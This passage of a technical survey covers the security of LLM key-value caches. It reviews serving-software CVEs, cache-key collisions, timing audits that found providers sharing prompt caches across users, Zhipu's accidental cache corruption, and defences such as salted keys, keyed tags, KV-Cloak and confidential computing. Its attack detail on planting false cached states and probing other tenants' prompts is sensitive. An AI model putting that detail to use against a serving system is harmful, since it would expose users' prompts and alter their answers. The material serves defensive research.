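Two SGLang flaws described in 2026 advisories are outside KV transfer, but either could let an attacker run code on a machine that serves the model. The first was in the system that processes images on separate machines before prefill. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-3060* (2026) gives it a severity score of 9.8 and lists versions 0.5.5 to 0.5.9 as affected. Version 0.5.10 fixed it. The second is in a backup system for models whose parts, called experts, run on different machines. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported no patch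 and no reply from the maintainers as of 16 July. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) gives this flaw a score of 9.1, and Enginsight's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) lists versions up to 0.5.14 as affected.

Most of these flaws give an attacker control of a serving worker, which is more than access to its cache. LMCache's standalone server, by contrast, stores states but doesn't run the model, so an attacker who controls only that server can't write answers but can change the states that many workers load. Cache tampering would then be a natural way to influence the answers, which makes the experiments that overwrote cached states directly relevant. The attacker would still have to find the right entries and replace them with states that have the intended effect.

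### Cache access without code execution

Some LMCache flaws give an attacker limited control over the cache without letting them run code. vuln.today, a site that collects vulnerability records, lists two with a severity of 8.8 in versions up to 0.5.5. Both involved a management service that listened on every network interface and required no login. One flaw let an attacker delete cached objects or reduce a tenant's storage quota until LMCache evicted that tenant's data. The other let an attacker disconnect servers from the group, overwrite quotas and send false events to the program that coordinates the servers.

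Deleting a cached state doesn't make an answer wrong, because the engine computes the state again. But deletion could help an attacker who uses colliding cache keys and has to store a false block before the genuine one. If the attacker could delete the genuine entry from a shared tier, they would no longer have to wait for a date change or an eviction, although workers might still hold the genuine states in their own memory. None of the records describes an attack that combines deletion with key collisions.

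Upgrading to LMCache 0.5.6 may still leave cached data open to unauthorized access. OffSeq's description of that version doesn't mention a login for the port through which workers share cached data. If the port still has none, a machine that can reach it might be able to read or store cached states, even though it can no longer run code remotely. The Hacker News reports that on 6 October a GitHub user alleged unauthenticated access to other tenants' cached data, but the maintainers had not confirmed this by the next day. According to the same article, one management server listened on every network interface in 0.5.5 but listens only on the local machine in the release candidates for 0.5.6.

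Before vLLM 0.30.0, released on 22 September 2026, a single request with a malformed cache salt could crash an engine connected to LMCache's standalone server. This denial-of-service flaw, which scored 6.5, let a customer disrupt the service but not read or change anyone's states.

OffSeq's *InternLM LMDeploy 0.9.0 through 0.18.0 contains an unbounded resource allocation vulnerability* (2026) describes another flaw that affects only availability. An unauthenticated attacker could exhaust the memory of the proxy that LMDeploy uses for disaggregated serving. The flaw has a severity score of 7.5, and the record is dated 26 November 2026.

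### Images that share an identifier

An attacker may also be able to make the model use the wrong states by sending images. LMCache's shared key includes an identifier for each image in the prompt. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3480* (2026) and Rapid7's *CVE-2026-10813* report that until version 0.5.5 this identifier had only 16 bits, which allows 65,536 values. Among about 300 images, there is a 50% chance that two share an identifier, and matching one particular image takes an attacker about 65,000 attempts on average. If the text around the images is also the same, LMCache can return states computed from the wrong image.

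The flaw scored only 3.6, or 1.1 on the newer version of the scale. Both scores are based on the assumptions that the attacker has local access and that the attack is complex. Assuming local access seems to understate the risk for a public service, because customers normally send images in ordinary requests. With so few possible identifiers, a busy service that receives many images with the same short question could also mix up some of the images by accident.

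vLLM's guide documents a related risk that involves no hash at all. A client may attach its own identifier to an image, and vLLM then uses it in place of a hash of the image's contents. If two customers use the same identifier for different images, vLLM ignores the later image and uses the cached results for the earlier one. An attacker who guessed that a company identifies its scans by filename, for example, could send a different picture under that name first. The model would then answer the company's question about the attacker's picture.

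The guide makes clients responsible for choosing random identifiers. It also recommends a separate cache salt for each tenant, which keeps tenants' prefix blocks apart. The same mix-up affects two other caches, which hold processed images and the vectors computed from them, but the guide doesn't state that the salt separates tenants in those caches. Clients that leave out the identifier avoid the problem, because vLLM then hashes the image.

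### Experiments on a real transfer path

None of the tampering experiments described so far altered KV data in transit between prefill and decode machines, or in the remote store of a working disaggregated deployment.

Ganesh and colleagues assume an attacker who can reach caches in storage or in transit, but they replaced the states inside the program generating the text. Wang, Huang and colleagues edited caches as they passed between agents in a research system they controlled. Song and colleagues showed that workers load the wrong states from real shared stores, but nobody had altered those states.

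Together, these results make it likely that a worker would also use deliberately altered states if they had the expected size and format. The advisories show that strangers could have reached some transfer services and stores on badly isolated networks. The evidence lacks a test in which someone changes a block on its way to a decode worker or in a remote store and then measures the effect on another user's answer.

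## What has been observed in deployed services

Outsiders can't inspect a commercial service's KV cache, but they can measure how quickly it starts replying. An early start suggests the server already held the states for that prompt. Researchers have used this signal to identify providers that let one customer's request load states computed for another. There is less evidence about what wrong states look like in production. The most detailed account concerns a company that accidentally corrupted its own caches.

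### How reply times reveal a shared cache

Suppose Alice sends a long prompt from one account and Bob sends a prompt with the same opening from another. If the accounts share a cache, the server skips most of Bob's prefill and his first token arrives sooner. Otherwise, Bob waits as long as he would for any new text of that length. He can limit the answer to one token, so the total response time equals the wait for the first token.

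One fast reply is weak evidence of a cache hit, because network delays and server load also affect reply times. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, compared 250 reply times from each of two procedures. In the first, an account sent 5,000 random letters that nobody had sent before. In the second, a "victim" account sent a text of this kind up to 25 times, and then an "attacker" account sent another with the same first 4,750 letters. Because the letters were random, a match in the cache could only come from the victim's requests.

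If the accounts share no cache, both sets of times should follow the same distribution. The researchers used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and reported sharing only if the probability of a gap that large arising by chance was below one in 100 million. They first tested one account against itself, then two users in the same organisation, then users in different organisations.

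### Seventeen providers in 2024

Gu and colleagues audited 17 providers in September and early October 2024. They detected caching at eight, and seven of those shared a cache between all users of at least one model:

| Provider | Model | Widest sharing detected |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity | Llama 3.1 8B | All users |
| Replicate | Llama 3 8B | All users |
| OpenAI, Microsoft Azure | text-embedding-3-small | All users |
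| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | One organisation |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | One organisation |

When OpenAI launched prompt caching, it said it did not share caches between organisations. The audit confirmed this for GPT-4o mini but not for OpenAI's embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. So a provider's general statement may not cover every model it serves.

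Timing tests can also fail to detect a cache. DeepSeek (2024) had announced in August that it was storing customers' contexts on disk, and its responses reported how many tokens came from the cache. Those counts showed that the researchers had produced cache hits, but response times did not differ significantly. Some of the other eight providers where the researchers detected no caching may also have had caches.

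The researchers notified the affected providers in October 2024. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed the embedding model before the paper appeared in February 2025. The count of seven therefore describes services in 2024 rather than current practice.

Newer software still produces the timing signal. On vLLM 0.26.0, Addagada found that caching a 1,447-token opening cut the wait from 104.1 to 38.7 milliseconds. With the llama.cpp engine on an Apple M4 computer, caching a 781-token opening cut it from 1,861 to 173 milliseconds. These were laboratory measurements. Song and colleagues also worked in a laboratory, where their attacker picked the victim's prompt from 100 candidates 93% of the time. None of these results show which commercial services share caches today.

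### From sharing to tampering

A fast reply shows that one account's request can load states computed for another, which some forms of tampering require, but not that those states are wrong. Exact prefix reuse is harmless, so an attacker needs another flaw, such as colliding cache keys or the reuse of text in a new context.

At the time of the audit, vLLM on Python 3.12 still had predictable cache keys. A provider that ran this combination and shared its cache between all users would have met two of the main conditions for a collision attack. Gu and colleagues tested only for sharing and did not know how the providers had implemented their caches.

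The audit also suggests how far a planted entry might spread. At most services, one request from the victim was enough for the attacker's account to get detectable hits. At OpenAI and Azure, 25 requests were needed for the embedding models, probably because those services sent requests at random to servers with separate caches. An attacker would have had to plant an entry on many of those servers to reach most users.

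Gu and colleagues also saw signs that caching changed a live service's output. When they repeatedly sent the same text to OpenAI's embedding model, each number in the unusually fast replies differed by between 0.00001 and 0.0001 from the number in most normal-speed replies. They suspect that OpenAI stored the cached states in a less precise format. Differences this small are unlikely to matter to a user, but they complicate any check that compares a cached answer with a fresh one, because a mismatch can occur without tampering.

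### Where providers now draw the boundary

Several large providers now state who can share a cache. OpenAI separates caches by organisation and by the region in which it processes data. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes separation by organisation on every platform that offers Claude, and on some platforms by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation. Microsoft separates caches by Azure subscription. DeepSeek's *Rate Limit & Isolation* describes an optional user identifier that separates the caches of end users within a single account.

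| Service | Widest group that can share a cache | Optional further separation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Organisation, within one processing region | Cache key for each customer or user |
| Claude through Anthropic's API, Claude Platform on AWS or Microsoft Foundry | Workspace | Not stated |
| Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud | Organisation | Not stated |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Azure subscription | Not stated |
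| DeepSeek | Account, as tested in 2024 | User identifier |

At the time of the audit, Anthropic's documentation described cache sharing across a whole organisation. Anthropic has since narrowed the boundary to workspaces, but not on Bedrock or Google Cloud, so how a company's caches are separated for the same model can depend on where it buys access.

Isolating caches by organisation separates one company from another, but not a company's own customers from each other. If a tax-advice app sends every customer's question through one OpenAI organisation, those customers can share a cache by default. OpenAI suggests giving each customer a separate key, which helps prevent one from probing the cache for another's text. Its documentation says in one place that the key separates cache reuse, and in others that it separates "cache accounting". The difference matters for tampering because a key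 that changed only the reported and billed token counts could hide a cache hit from a curious customer, but both customers' requests might still use the same cached states.

DeepInfra, one of the seven providers in the 2024 table, offers a similar key. According to its documentation, requests with the same key and model share a KV cache even if their openings are not identical. Taken literally, this would mean that the service reuses states after different text, the practice HijackKV exploits. It may instead mean only that related requests go to the same store, where the server still looks for exact matches.

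Providers also keep cached states for different lengths of time, which affects how long a wrong one could do harm:

- Anthropic holds them in memory for at least five minutes or an hour, depending on the customer's choice, and restarts the clock each time a request uses them.
- OpenAI keeps some in encrypted storage attached to the GPU machines for up to 24 hours.
- DeepSeek's *Context Caching* describes storage on disk, usually for a few hours to a few days after the last use.

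### Corrupted caches behind GLM-5

KV cache errors have affected users without any attacker. Zhipu AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM-5 models, handles hundreds of millions of coding agent calls a day and runs prefill and decode on separate machines. Users complained of garbled text, repetition and rare characters during complex tasks. According to the news summary *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, the company's engineering post, *Scaling Pain of Coding Agent Serving*, traces these faults to its KV caches.

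Zhipu's engineers could not reproduce the failures in a standard test environment, which suggested that the model was not the main cause. They then imitated live conditions, changed the ratio of prefill to decode machines and raised the load until 3 to 5 of every 10,000 requests failed. They took weeks to trace the failures to two race conditions, which are bugs whose effect depends on the order of two events.

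The first was in the transfer from prefill to decode. The repair implies roughly this sequence:

1. The service stops a request while the prefill machine still has states to send, or is in the middle of sending them.
2. The decode machine frees the memory reserved for that request and gives it to a new one.
3. The late states arrive by RDMA and overwrite part of the new request's cache.
4. The model continues the new request from a mixture of the two.

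The network card accepted the late write because the address and permissions were still valid. The new request's block table would also have been correct. As with BlockJack, a model read states from somebody else's request, but the accident changed the contents of the right block instead of pointing to the wrong one.

After the repair, the decode machine notifies the prefill machine when it stops a request. The decode machine reuses the memory only after the prefill machine confirms that no write has started or that every write has finished.

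The second bug involved HiCache, SGLang's shared cache tier. The server loaded stored states into the GPU while the model was computing, without ensuring that the states arrived before the model read them. Zhipu made the computation wait for the load to finish. Other operators who used the same HiCache code may have had this problem too.

The engineers found that they could detect the failures by tracking how many tokens were accepted during speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the main model accepts those that fit its own predictions. Garbled text coincided with very few accepted tokens, and repetition with unusually many. Zhipu now stops an answer longer than 128 tokens if the average accepted run falls below 1.4 tokens. It also stops an answer if the acceptance rate exceeds 0.96.

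These limits are suited to detecting answers that have visibly broken down. Most of the wrong answers that followed simulated bit flips were fluent, and answers like these would probably stay within the limits. The investigation also began with complaints about visibly broken text, so the engineers may have missed requests in which wrong states produced readable text.

### Why tampering could go unnoticed

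None of the experiments or advisories described so far documents anyone maliciously altering the cached states of a live service. This is weak evidence that such attacks have never happened, because neither operators nor customers could easily notice one.

Operators usually monitor their caches for speed and cost. According to a description quoted by Willison (2026), the team behind the coding agent Claude Code runs alerts on the cache hit rate and declares an incident when it falls too low. Deleting cached states might trigger such an alert, but an attacker could plant false states without triggering it, because every request that loaded them would count as a hit.

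Customers have less information for detecting tampering. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek report how many tokens came from the cache, but not which request produced the cached states or whether those states are correct. Repeating a request may not reveal tampering either. OpenAI warns that identical requests can produce different outputs, so a changed answer is not in itself suspicious. The second request may also go to a machine that doesn't hold the false entry.

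Anthropic never writes KV caches to disk. This protects privacy, but an investigator who hears of a strange answer the next day may find that the cached states, and any evidence of tampering in them, are gone.

A customer who suspects the cache can run a rough test by changing the first few words of the prompt, which forces the server to compute new states for everything after the change. If the answers to the original and altered prompts differ consistently over many repeats, and the change in wording can't explain the difference, the cached states are a likely cause. OpenAI offers no way to clear an entry manually, so the customer would have to keep using the altered prompt until the old entry expired.

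## Tests and costs of isolation and integrity checks

Operators can't rely on noticing strange answers, so they need defences that work before the model reads a wrong state. Isolation stops one tenant's requests from loading states that another tenant's requests produced. Integrity checks reject states that differ from what the engine wrote. Encryption hides cached states from outsiders, but some forms would let altered states through without an error.

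### Separate engines, separate pools and salted keys

| Arrangement | What it separates | What tenants still share |
|---|---|---|
| One engine per tenant | Cached blocks, block tables and cache keys | The network, any external store and sometimes the physical machine |
| One engine, one cache pool per tenant | Cached blocks and the space for them | The engine, its block table and the GPU |
| One pool with salted keys | Cache lookups | The engine, its block table, the GPU and the cache space |

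Any of these should stop an ordinary customer from planting states for another tenant, if the shared cache tier follows the same boundaries. Only separate engines also limit the harm from BlockJack's redirected reads.

Giving each tenant a separate engine requires the most hardware. Each engine needs its own copy of the model, about 16 GB for 8 billion parameters in BF16, and one tenant's idle engine can't serve another tenant's requests.

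Separate pools avoid the extra copies but divide the cache space. *Preserving Admission Responsibility in Multi-Tenant Large Language Model Prefix Caches* (2026) uses fixed, equal pools in vLLM as its example of hard isolation, where no group can borrow another's unused space. Its attack tests include four popular prompt openings of 1,536 tokens each, which together fill 384 blocks. If eight groups split 2,400 blocks equally, each would get 300, and the four openings would not fit in one group's pool even while the other groups were idle.

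Salted keys need very little computation. Addagada derives each tenant's salt from a server secret and the tenant's identity, so tenants can't choose or guess a salt. Addagada measured an overhead of 1.33 microseconds per lookup.

Whoever applies the salt must be able to tell tenants apart. For relay services that send many customers' requests through one provider account, *KeyPooling* (2026) proposes that the relay compute a separate 128-bit namespace from the customer, model, deployment and policy version. By its formula, the chance that any two of a million customers would share a namespace is below 10^-26, even with two valid versions for each customer. A routing hint provides weaker isolation. According to *CacheProbe* (2026), OpenAI's cache key only influences which server handles a request, so two customers with different keys can still share a cache.

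Tenants sharing an engine also depend on its bookkeeping. *KVGuard* (2026) adds a second set of records to vLLM and SGLang and checks cache reads and writes against those records, including copies to other storage and transfers from prefill to decode. Such checks are suited to catching bugs like the late writes at Zhipu, but they can't detect changes made to the bytes from outside the engine.

### The price of a lost cache hit

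A tenant with its own salt has to compute prompt openings that other tenants have already cached. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) found that one cache hit on an Nvidia L40S GPU saves 68 milliseconds for 1,024 tokens and about 300 milliseconds for 4,096. The total loss depends on how many hits cross tenant boundaries, which Addagada did not measure. It is probably small for coding agents, which mostly reuse their own history, and larger for an application whose many customers share one long system prompt.

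Duplicate entries also fill the cache sooner. The closest measurement is from Song and colleagues, who saw throughput fall sharply when they separated configurations rather than tenants.

Addagada suggests a compromise that starts salting only where prompts diverge. With a shared opening of 2,000 tokens and a private ending of 119, the estimated wait for the first token is 41.2 milliseconds, which keeps 93% of the benefit of full sharing. With a shared opening of 1,500 tokens, only 63% of the benefit remains. Addagada reasons that the shared part reveals nothing about who sent what. But the shared part is the most valuable target for tampering, because one altered block there still reaches every tenant.

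Other proposals keep the whole cache shared and try to hide the hits. Sun and Xiao show that this is difficult because a hit frees computing time, so every request queued behind it finishes earlier, and an attacker can time those requests instead. Their attack distinguished cached from uncached text almost perfectly, even when the hit itself looked like a miss. They also prove that if sharing leaks nothing, tenants within normal rate limits get no benefit from each other's cached text. They recommend a separate salt for each group that doesn't trust the others.

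Hiding cache hits would not stop tampering, because requests would still load other tenants' states. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) allows the first hit by another user and restricts the block afterwards. This limits how much an attacker can learn by repeated probing, but a single hit can deliver a planted state.

### Checksums and keyed tags

A checksum like the one Yamamoto and Matsuura added to vLLM catches accidental corruption, but someone who can write to the store can replace a block and its checksum together, because the method for computing the checksum is public.

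A keyed tag, or message authentication code, lets the reader of a cache block detect altered data. The writer computes the tag from the data and a secret key, and the reader repeats the calculation and compares the tags. An attacker without the key can change the block but can't compute a valid tag for the new contents.

A tag over the data alone would still let an attacker move a genuine block, together with its tag, to a place where it doesn't belong. The tag therefore has to cover the block's identity as well:

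tag = MAC_K(tenant, model version, adapter, prefix hash, layer, position, time period, data)

Each omitted field would allow a different substitution:

| Omitted field | What an attacker could substitute |
|---|---|
| Tenant | A block that another tenant's request produced |
| Model version | States from before an update, or in another number format |
| Adapter | States for the same prompt under another customer's adapter |
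| Prefix hash | States for different text, or for the same words after different text |
| Layer | The block for layer 5 in place of the block for layer 20 |
| Position | A passage's states from elsewhere in a prompt, with wrongly rotated keys |
| Time period | An old block that was valid when the engine wrote it |
| Data | Any states at all |

Some of these fields overlap. If the prefix hash covers everything from the first token, it already determines the block's position, so a separate position field matters mainly for position-independent reuse. A block from another tenant with the same tokens and configuration should contain the right states, so omitting the tenant field mostly weakens privacy, unless someone has planted that block through another flaw.

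The reader must derive a block's identifying fields from the request it is serving. If it read them from the store, an attacker could supply an old block with its old fields, and the tag would match.

### Replay of an old block

An attacker could copy a block and its tag and put them back later. With exact prefix reuse this is often harmless, because the same text and model give the same states. It does harm if the copied block was already wrong, for example because an attacker controlled a worker or an operator replaced an adapter's weights without renaming the adapter. Cleaning the store would not help if the attacker could restore the bad entry afterwards.

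If the tag includes the date, a block tagged on Monday fails the check on Tuesday. Shorter periods give an attacker less time to replay an old block, but the service has to recompute or retag its blocks more often. For private states, the writer can add a number that is valid only once. This doesn't work for a shared opening, which many requests have to read. The reader also needs a record of used numbers and expired periods, stored so that an attacker can't replace it with an earlier copy.

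### How long a tag check takes

The key-value cache for a 1,000-token prefix on Qwen3-8B occupies about 147 MB. Checking it at an assumed 2 GB per second would take 74 milliseconds, slightly more than the 68 milliseconds that a cache hit of similar length saved in Sun and Xiao's tests. At that speed, recomputing the prefix would be about as fast as checking and reusing the cache.

Real hardware is faster. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report that one processor core reaches about 13.9 GB per second with AES-256-GCM, a standard method that encrypts data and computes a keyed tag in one pass. At that speed, the prefix takes 11 milliseconds. It takes 15 milliseconds at the speed of their encrypted connection between processor and GPU, which ran at about 10 GB per second. Most of the saving remains in both cases, although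 the comparison combines different machines and models.

Complete software can be much slower than the cipher alone. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which AES encryption took 3,021 milliseconds per gigabyte. At that speed, encrypting the same prefix would take about 445 milliseconds, and caching would save no time. Whether keyed tags are fast enough to use therefore depends mostly on the implementation.

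### KV-Cloak and its weakness

Luo and colleagues wanted to stop a cloud operator from reading users' prompts out of stored caches. Their scheme, KV-Cloak, disguises each block K as

K′ = S P (K + A) M

S and M are secret matrices that mix the block's rows and columns, P shuffles its tokens into a new random order, and A adds large marker values. The engine uses the markers to find where the shuffle put A's rows, then subtracts those rows. It leaves the tokens shuffled because their order within a block doesn't affect attention. Disguising the data took 15.4 milliseconds per gigabyte. In a simulated split between prefill and decode, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a broad knowledge test stayed at 66.8%.

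KV-Cloak has no integrity check. The engine removes the disguise from whatever bytes it finds, so if an attacker adds a small matrix E to the stored block, the engine recovers the shuffled states plus S⁻¹EM⁻¹ and reports no error. An attacker who doesn't know the secrets can't choose the effect of such an edit, but they could replace the block with another one disguised with the same secrets, and the engine would decode it normally. These effects follow from the formula, but nobody has tested them.

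*When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that also breaks the scheme's secrecy. The attacker sends prompts that repeat a single token. All 16 rows of a block are then identical in the first layer's values, so shuffling them changes only where the marker row lands. That leaves 16 possible results instead of about 21 trillion, and the differences between them reveal the secret matrices. The attacker needs read access to the stored cache and a request processed under the same secrets as the victim's. Across 3,000 real prompts and 11 models, the attack recovered every token in the blocks, though not their order within each block. The developers confirmed the flaw. Someone who recovered the secrets might also be able to write chosen states, but Yi and colleagues tested only reading.

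Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it can't read, adds far more overhead. According to *Cachemir* (2026), the encrypted cache for 1,024 tokens of Llama-3-8B takes up about 17 GB, more than 100 times its normal size. Homomorphic encryption also doesn't provide integrity by itself, because it is designed to let someone without the key transform the encrypted data.

### Encryption with a keyed tag

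Yi and colleagues also built VeilKV, which encrypts stored states and adds a keyed tag. The tag links each private block to its model, owner, request and key period, and to the public opening before it. Users can still share the opening if the operator's policy allows it.

In tests that altered the stored data, truncated it and changed its identifying fields, VeilKV rejected all 493,640 invalid inputs before any states reached the model. It also rejected a reused request number, even after a restart. In vLLM, two small models gave exactly the same output from protected and unprotected caches. These experiments are the most direct test of a keyed tag on KV states, but they cover stored caches and not transfers between prefill and decode machines. A real service would also need hardware to protect the keys and prevent rollbacks.

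VeilKV is slow. With Llama-3.1-8B, it took 103 milliseconds to protect the states of the shortest prompts and 555 for the longest, which had 512 to 767 tokens. Recovery took 37 to 494 milliseconds. The test used 32-bit numbers, which double the size of the cache, but throughput for the longest prompts was still only about 0.3 to 0.4 GB per second. Copying between the GPU and CPU accounts for part of the delay. In the same comparison, KV-Cloak took 32 to 33 milliseconds to protect a prompt and 50 to 52 to recover it, running without the optimisation that builds part of the disguise into the model's weights.

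### Confidential computing on GPUs

Confidential computing protects a whole running system from the company or administrator that operates the machine. The processor encrypts the memory of a virtual machine and detects changes to it, including replayed data. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs extend this protection to computation on the GPU and encrypt the links to it. A customer can check a signed measurement of the software before sending any data. Confidential computing protects both secrecy and integrity within this boundary, though Asad and Grunseid measured only its speed and assumed it was secure.

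GPU memory is a partial exception. According to *CloakLM* (2026), the hardware controls which software can access this memory but leaves the contents unencrypted. The access control stops other programs from writing directly to a cached block, but it doesn't protect the block against a physical bit flip.

In Asad and Grunseid's tests on B200 GPUs, a well-configured service lost about 1 to 3% of its throughput. Unmodified serving software lost 30 to 40%, mainly because the processor had to wait for each small encrypted copy. Asad and Grunseid advise operators to keep KV caches on the GPU, since loading them from main memory uses the slow encrypted link.

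Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured that case on a B300. Transfer speed from main memory to the GPU fell from 55 to 11 GB per second, and restoring a 1.1 GiB cached prefix raised the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. When they turned off vLLM's overlapping of copies and computation, the wait dropped to 413 milliseconds. With that setting, however, throughput on a larger model was 9% lower than on an ordinary server with default scheduling. These are single runs, but they suggest that offloading is workable if operators adjust the scheduler.

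The protection is weakest where serving systems share caches, because it covers main memory inside the protected virtual machine but not a database or disk outside it. Luo and colleagues note that confidential services deliberately keep large caches outside the boundary to save time. States stored there need their own encryption and tags. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) describes an alternative for a single machine that avoids the overhead of encryption by having a trusted monitor keep offloaded blocks in protected memory and record who owns them.

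Confidential mode is even harder to use with disaggregated serving because it blocks direct transfers between a GPU and a network card, which forces states to pass through main memory on both machines. Neither study measured this arrangement. Yin and Wang also found that customers who use several linked GPUs can't verify the software that controls the switch between them.

### A compromised worker and recomputed samples

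A keyed tag proves that someone with the key wrote the block. A serving worker needs the key to write its own blocks, so an attacker who controls the worker can produce valid tags for false states. Encryption has the same weakness. Confidential computing confirms which software started on the machine, but it doesn't stop an attacker who exploits a flaw in that software later. Giving each worker its own signing key would stop a compromised worker from forging other workers' blocks, but that worker could still sign false blocks of its own.

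Detecting such blocks requires a trusted machine to recompute them from the original text. Checking a random 1% of cache hits would use up roughly 1% of the computation that caching saves, or about 0.7 milliseconds per 1,024-token hit on average, based on Sun and Xiao's figures. Checking every hit would cancel the saving. Checking a single block near the end of a prompt takes almost as much computation as checking the whole prompt, because the block's states depend on everything before it.

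Sampling is good at finding widespread tampering and poor at finding a single altered block. If each block has an independent chance p of a check, the chance of catching at least one of m altered blocks is

1 − (1 − p)^m

Checking a random 1% of blocks has a 63% chance of catching at least one altered block if 100 are altered, and a 1% chance if only one is. An operator could improve the odds by always checking the blocks for shared system prompts, which are few and reach the most users.

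The comparison also needs some tolerance because a GPU doesn't always reproduce the same bits when it recomputes a discarded block, as Yamamoto and Matsuura found. An attacker could try to hide small edits within that tolerance. These edits could still do harm, since even the smallest bit flips changed some answers in Yamamoto and Matsuura's experiment.

Researchers have developed similar checks for customers who don't trust the company running a model:

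- *DiFR* (2025) replays sampled outputs on a trusted copy of the model. It relies on faults appearing consistently across many answers, which selective tampering might not do.
- *TOPLOC* (2025) compares compact records of the model's internal numbers. As *VeriLLM* (2025) points out, this still requires a trusted party to rerun the computation.
- *VeriLLM* also describes a scheme that samples KV caches and recomputes parts of them. A worker that could predict the sample might leave those parts intact.

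Mathematical proofs of correct computation would remove the need for a trusted rerun, but *TOPLOC* cites a figure of about 15 minutes to generate a proof for a single inference on a 13-billion-parameter model. None of these methods has a published test against deliberately altered cached states.

### Defences by level of access

In the table, "tested" means the defence stopped an attack or failure of that kind in a real or simulated experiment. "Argued" means the protection follows from the design but has not been tested in this way. "Open" means the defence doesn't address that access or its effect is unknown.

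| Defence | Ordinary requests | Code on the same machine | Network between workers | Write access to shared store | Control of a worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate engine and store per tenant | argued | argued, for redirected reads | open | argued, limits harm to one tenant | argued, limits harm to one tenant |
| Separate pools in one engine | argued | open | open | open | open |
| Salt in every cache key | tested | open | open | open | open |
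| SHA-256 cache keys | argued | open | open | open | open |
| Provenance in shared keys | tested | open | open | open | open |
| Block checksum | open | tested | open | open | open |
| Assignment validation | open | tested | open | open | open |
| Authenticated network encryption | open | open | argued | open | open |
| KV-Cloak | open | open | open | open | open |
| Encryption with keyed tags | open | argued, for offloaded copies | argued | tested | open |
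| Confidential computing | open | argued, for main memory | open | open | open |
| Recomputing a sample | argued | argued | argued | argued | argued |
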